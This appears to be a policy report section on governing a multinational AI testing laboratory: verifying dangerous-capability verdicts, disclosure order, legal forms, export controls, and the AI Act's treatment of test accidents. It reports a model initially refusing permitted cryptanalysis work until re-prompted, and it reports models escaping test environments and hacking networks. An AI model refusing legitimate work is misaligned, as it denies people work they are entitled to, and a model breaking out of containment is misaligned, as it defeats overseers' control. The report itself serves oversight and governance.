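Declassification can also show whether the laboratory was honest. Before the test, it could put the tasks, threshold and scoring rules in a sealed file and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It should first add a long random number to the file so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses against the fingerprint. Years later, anyone could check whether the released file matches the fingerprint. This would expose a laboratory that had changed the threshold after seeing the score, but not one that had chosen easy tasks from the start.

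### Can the public trust a verdict it cannot check?

Outsiders can sometimes check that an attack works without learning how it works. To test a claim about breaking encryption, they could create a new secret key, give the laboratory only what an attacker would have, and see whether the laboratory recovers the key. In the water company example, reviewers could build a practice network that the laboratory had never seen and watch the model attack it. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but would no longer depend entirely on the laboratory.

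Other claims take much longer to check. Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK code and see that it works, while a modest improvement to an impractical attack is harder to verify. Anthropic's results included one such improvement, to an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos Preview found it in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

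A verdict that a model is *not* dangerous is the hardest to trust, because the testers may have failed to bring out its abilities. In the AES work, the model at first refused to try, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. It succeeded only after a researcher changed its instructions and repeatedly prompted it to look for new ideas. Testers who had stopped after the first runs might have reported that it could not do the work.

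A reassuring verdict should therefore include an account of how hard the testers tried. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members work in several countries, similarly urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

CIRG has also shown how outside reviewers can help the public interpret a frightening result. On 16 November Anthropic gave several CIRG members its findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Two weeks later CIRG published an assessment confirming that the findings mattered in theory. But it calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of NIST's standards, and it advised people to keep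 moving to the new standards.

The government's warning on 2 December went less well. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both may be true, since a serious threat can be years away, but readers lacked the details to judge. A shared laboratory could avoid some of this confusion if all its members used the same scale, with separate ratings for severity and urgency.

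For the most dangerous tests, then, the public can have good reasons to trust a verdict, but not the kind of proof it had with HAWK. Reviewers provide some of those reasons if they are allowed to publish their disagreement, but very few if the laboratory can dismiss them for disagreeing.

### Would member governments leak the findings or exploit them?

The December case is mildly encouraging about leaks. Talks between the companies and the American government began in the summer, and VandeHei reports that the secret was kept for months. Online rumours about AI and encryption had spread by 29 November, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), but a week later the companies could still decline to name an algorithm. A discovery's existence seems harder to hide than its method. However, this secret was shared mainly with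 one government, and a laboratory that sends details to seven governments creates many more opportunities for a leak.

It is also unclear how much America's allies knew. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies joined the call for a faster move to the new standards. But the US government is the only one the companies mention reporting their findings to. Governments can evidently act on a warning and a recommended fix, and may not need the method behind them.

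Exploitation is the greater worry, because a government may keep a finding secret in order to use it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. The NSA's attack tool, EternalBlue, leaked that April, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations that had not installed the patch. There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI reported, but it knew about them for several months while most defenders did not.

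Controlling the order of disclosure offers better protection than asking member governments to promise not to use the laboratory's findings for attacks, because other members would have little chance of catching a government that broke its promise. If maintainers learn of a flaw first and governments are initially told only which systems are at risk and how to protect them, an intelligence service has less to exploit and less time to do it. The laboratory could send technical details to a government's defensive cyber agency if that agency had to repair something itself. It could also give each recipient a slightly different version, which might help trace a leak.

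This arrangement will displease governments that paid for the laboratory but learn less than a software company does. It also depends on maintainers acting quickly. Anthropic warns that AI already finds more bugs than people can easily check and repair, so the laboratory might have to pay for some of the repairs.

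## Who decides, and whose law applies?

A laboratory that warns software maintainers before it warns its own member governments needs a legal right to do so. Without one, a government could overrule the staff, search the offices or order the director to hand over the findings. The laboratory's legal form affects how easily a government could do this.

### Three legal forms

CERN is a treaty organisation. CFG recommends a joint undertaking for the laboratory it proposes, and EFAI's founders want a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC).

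| | Treaty organisation (CERN) | Joint undertaking | EDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Member states, one vote each | Depends on the founding regulation; the Commission often has half the votes | States that contribute; others may also vote, but states keep a joint majority |
| Who can stop a project? | The council | The governing board, often only if the Commission agrees | The assembly of members |
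| May the host state enter and inspect? | Only with the director-general's consent, except in emergencies | Generally not without permission, as with the EU's own buildings | Yes, under its ordinary laws |
| Who pays for harm? | The organisation, but victims can't normally sue it in national courts | The undertaking, from its own budget | The EDIC; members risk only their contributions unless they agree to more |

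CERN's council settles most questions by simple majority, so one country cannot stop an experiment. The site straddles the border between France and Switzerland, and its immunity keeps out both countries' police. This immunity would be valuable for a restricted tier because a host government could not enter and copy the weights. But it also keeps out safety inspectors and leaves victims dependent on arbitration or the organisation's goodwill. CERN has partly solved the inspection problem through an agreement, signed in 2010, that lets French and Swiss radiation authorities check its installations together. An AI laboratory could give the EU's AI Office a similar right.

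CFG rejects a treaty mainly because treaties take years to negotiate. It prefers a joint undertaking, a body that the EU sets up by regulation with partners such as governments and companies. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/2085* (2021) created nine of them at once. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating 10 months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking can also take private money and admit non-EU countries. However, CFG warns that unclear responsibilities and hiring rules slowed EuroHPC's recruitment, and EU auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff. CFG commissioned a legal comparison of six existing institutions, none of them an EDIC.

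#### What an EDIC would mean for EFAI

The European Union created the EDIC in a 2022 decision on digital policy. An assembly of members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. The Commission attends without a vote, and can veto only decisions about work that the EU's central programmes help to fund. That veto is of little use in an emergency, because it can block a decision to start a project but can't stop a running one that the assembly wants to continue. If EFAI's seven states had equal votes, four could continue a test that the other three thought reckless.

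Some of the rules fit badly with a restricted tier. The assembly has to publish its decisions within 15 days. Other EU countries may join at any time on fair and reasonable terms, and a country that contributes nothing can become an observer just by notifying the consortium. EFAI could probably follow these rules and still have a restricted tier if its statutes separated membership from access to restricted work. The assembly could then publish its decision to restrict a project without publishing the evidence.

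An EDIC also lacks CERN's immunity. The host state can recognise it as an international body, but only for VAT and excise duty. The 2022 decision does not stop police from searching its offices. Where EU law leaves a gap, the law of the country where the EDIC has its seat applies to its internal affairs. EFAI expects to use public computers in several countries, so a prosecutor far from its head office might be able to seize a machine that holds its weights or those of a company that lent it a model.

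Compensation could be a serious weakness. If an agent under test did €500 million of damage to a hospital network and the consortium had €200 million, the hospitals might never recover the other €300 million. The members would be liable only up to the amount of their contributions, and the EU would not be liable at all. The members can accept more liability in the statutes. An EDIC that runs dangerous tests should have either a guarantee from its members or enough insurance.

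Victims may also struggle to prove their case. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap left when the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals, not organisations such as hospitals, and excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion might cover a non-profit laboratory's open weights. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori points out that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against its will. It is unclear how much care an AI developer would need to have taken for that defence to work.

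The main attraction of an EDIC is probably speed, though the wait varies. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all founders of EFAI, already have an EDIC for shared digital infrastructure, based in Paris, according to Open Future's *The European Commission Launches Digital Commons EDIC* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set it up less than four months after they applied. A different group of countries waited almost a year for the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025). A year's wait would make EFAI miss its planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

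### When a partner becomes an adversary

CERN's break with Russia shows how a shared laboratory can remove a partner. Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes worked there under a cooperation agreement. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and refused new collaborations. But it let the existing agreement run until 30 November 2024, when the agreement expired, 33 months after the invasion.

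About 500 scientists from Russian institutes then lost access to the site and their part in its experiments. They kept what they had learned and can still read CERN's papers and use its public data. The detector parts their institutes had built stayed at CERN, where other teams took over running them.

The council left two exceptions. It excluded institutes rather than nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could carry on. It also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an international organisation, but Russia hosts it and is its main funder, and Ukrainian physicists objected.

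This was a reasonable compromise for open research because the long notice gave other teams time to take over and let students finish their work. In a restricted tier, 33 months would be far too long. An AI laboratory needs one procedure that lets its director suspend a country's access to restricted work within hours, and a slower one for deciding whether that country may stay in the open tier. An exception for an organisation like the one in Dubna would also be much riskier if it gave people access to a dangerous model.

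A departing country may also host some of the computers. Cancelling badges, as CERN could do in Geneva, would not stop a founding state that left EFAI on bad terms from keeping the machines, and perhaps the weights on them. The laboratory could reduce this danger by keeping restricted models out of countries where it doesn't control the hardware, and by holding the encryption keys elsewhere.

Expelling a member is harder than letting an agreement lapse. CERN's convention allows expulsion if a country breaks its obligations and two thirds of all members agree. In a laboratory with seven members, that would take five votes. The 2022 decision has no expulsion procedure for EDICs and leaves membership changes to each consortium's statutes. CFG thinks many international institutions neglect this problem, and wants suspension and expulsion rules in place from the start. EFAI's founders would find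 such rules easier to agree on now, while none of them expects to be the target.

### Export controls

Every EU country applies the same regulation on dual-use exports, but each has its own licensing authority. Most transfers between EU countries need no licence, so EFAI's seven founders could share nearly all their results with one another. CFG would also admit Canada, Switzerland and the UK as founding members. A standing authorisation covers many exports to these three countries but excludes some of the most sensitive items.

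The controls on technology do not apply to information that is already public or to "basic scientific research", which the regulation defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. A study of how a model represents grammar should qualify. A test of whether a model can break into a water company's network has an obvious practical aim, so the laboratory should not count on the exception for its records.

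A record needs a licence only if its information is on the control list or has a suspected military or weapons use. The list includes technology for developing certain hacking tools, with an exception for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. The laboratory could therefore normally warn a software company in California about a flaw without a licence, but it might need one to send the full attack logs to a university there. The Dutch dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper did not settle how far the research exception goes, because the appeal court never ruled on that question.

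American rules are broader in that they can treat sharing information with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. European rules mostly apply when information crosses the EU's border, though narrower controls also cover technical help for weapons or military uses. A visitor from outside the EU might therefore be free to read a result in Paris but need a licence to email it home. A laboratory that borrows an American model may have to follow both sets of rules, and the stricter set will often determine who can work on the model.

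The laboratory should ask for licences that cover a whole project and its named partners. Even then, authorities in different countries may disagree about what the list covers. The members could agree to send all applications through the authority in the country where the laboratory has its seat, but the other members would have to accept its judgement.

### One country's clearance in another country's laboratory

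Each government vets people for access to secrets under its own laws. EU and NATO countries accept one another's clearances for certain shared secrets, but Poland does not have to show Polish secrets to someone with a Finnish clearance. These arrangements would probably not cover a laboratory's model weights and test records unless a government or an EU body classified them.

If each of EFAI's seven founders repeated a three-month check in turn, a new employee would wait 21 months to start work. The founders could avoid this by agreeing that a check by any one of them is enough for access to the laboratory's own secrets. Each government could still withhold information it had supplied. The European Space Agency offers a precedent for such an agreement, because its member states have a separate agreement on protecting the classified information they exchange through it.

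The agreement would protect the laboratory only as well as the least thorough member's vetting, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted to place someone there would go through that member. The founders would therefore need a common minimum standard and a way for one government to raise a concern about another's candidate without exposing its sources. They would also need a procedure for people whom no member can easily clear, such as an Indian engineer who has just moved to Helsinki.

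### Does the EU's AI Act cover accidents during testing?

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that developers build and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the first exemption narrowly. The Act separates scientific research from research aimed at a product but defines neither, so Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it, but not a model that the developer uses to improve its next product. Pistillo admits that scale is an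 unreliable guide, since CERN's collider is enormous but is used for scientific research.

EFAI's founders want new companies as well as new science, so few of its large models would have science as their sole purpose. The second exemption would cover much of their development, but it should end when the laboratory publishes the weights. It might end sooner if, as Pistillo argues, a developer can put a model into service by using it internally, for instance to write code, though this remains an open question.

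*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face has made the question urgent because the main model involved was for internal use only. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two different views given to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act plainly leaves out development and testing. An anonymous Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

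A month earlier the Commission had told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. That fits a model the developer later sells in Europe, but it is harder to apply to a prototype that never leaves the company because, as Gori says, the Act is built around products entering a market.

The official's position makes some sense. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and few people would want the law to ignore such a virus just because nobody had meant to sell it. But if the Act applies only once a model has escaped, the regulator can act only after the damage is done. Also, if two laboratories ran the same careless test and a model escaped from only one of them, only that laboratory would have broken the law.

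#### What the Commission has done so far

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents. The next day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Officials can now demand technical records, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

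In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the Office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Soares also reports that Brussels had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on an earlier escape, in May, which suggests that officials think at least some duties already apply during testing.

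By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation and was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open that month or in January. They suggested the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, which could keep the exemption from applying. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million would be about 9 per cent of EFAI's yearly private funding.

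Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest power is to keep a model off the European market, which has little effect on a model that nobody sells. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators might instead require limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

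Without waiting for the courts, a shared laboratory could promise in its statutes to report escapes to the AI Office and admit the Office's inspectors, whether or not the Act requires this. However, the Commission would be in an awkward position as both EFAI's partner and its regulator. The Act's scientific panel could help by reviewing serious incidents at the laboratory. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

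### A safety office that can halt work

Outside regulators and assemblies of governments are too slow to stop a test that is going wrong. AISI's security team isolated its machines within an hour of an alert, and seven governments could hardly have agreed to do that so quickly. CFG would give its laboratory two independent expert boards, one for its mission and one for scaling and deployment, but they would mainly offer guidance, and the member countries would keep ultimate control.

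The case for giving a safety office the power to halt work is that researchers and managers have reasons to carry on. A team may be days away from a result, or a director may have promised a minister a new model by spring. The ESRF's Safety Group can refuse an experiment before it starts, and American national laboratories let ordinary workers stop a task they think is about to hurt someone. An AI safety office would need similar authority to stop tests already under way, and it would have to be able to cut off a model without the project leader's help.

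Cautious officials may halt too much research, and the amount lost depends on how many projects each halt affects. In a restricted tier with 100 projects, 12 false alarms a year that each halted one project for three days would lose 36 project-days, about 0.1 per cent of the year's total. If each alarm closed the whole tier, the loss would be 3,600 project-days, or almost 10 per cent. Giving officials the power to halt research is therefore much less disruptive if the computers let staff isolate one project at a time.

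Political control is a harder problem. A government could press the safety office to stop a project that competes with one of its own companies, or to leave a favourite project alone. A single fixed term for the head of the office would reduce this pressure, as would a ban on taking instructions from governments, like the one that covers CERN's staff. The office should be able to stop work but not choose projects. Its orders could lapse after three days unless a small panel of outside experts confirmed them. It should also have to give written reasons, even if only people with security clearance can read them in full.

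#### Staff who report problems

A safety office can act only on what it hears about. EU law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and according to JURIST, the Commission has created confidential channels for them. But the EU's whistleblower rules leave national laws on classified information in place, so an engineer could still commit a crime by reporting a dangerous test to someone not authorized to hear about it. The laboratory should name someone outside its management who has clearance to hear such reports. Visiting researchers need the same protection, because they are employed elsewhere and the laboratory can simply end their access.

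In a laboratory with CERN's immunity, staff who lost their jobs after reporting a problem could not normally go to a national court. CERN's own employees can take disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, but that tribunal does not decide whether an experiment is safe.

Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may come from people who want to damage a rival or learn what another team is doing. Investigating them takes time, but the laboratory can reduce this burden by having the safety office sort reports quickly and by telling the accused team only what it needs to know.

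#### Outside auditors

Auditors can check whether the safety office and the managers are doing what they claim. The EU's Court of Auditors examines joint undertakings every year, but it looks mostly at their finances and administration. An AI laboratory would also need technical auditors who can ask why the safety office let a particular experiment go ahead.

Researchers may reasonably fear that audits will take up their time, and governments may fear that an auditor is a spy. Seven national audits of two weeks each would take 14 weeks a year and give seven teams access to the restricted tier. One joint team, with a member from each country that wanted one, could do the work in much less time. The governments would have to accept its findings, including findings about projects they had paid for.
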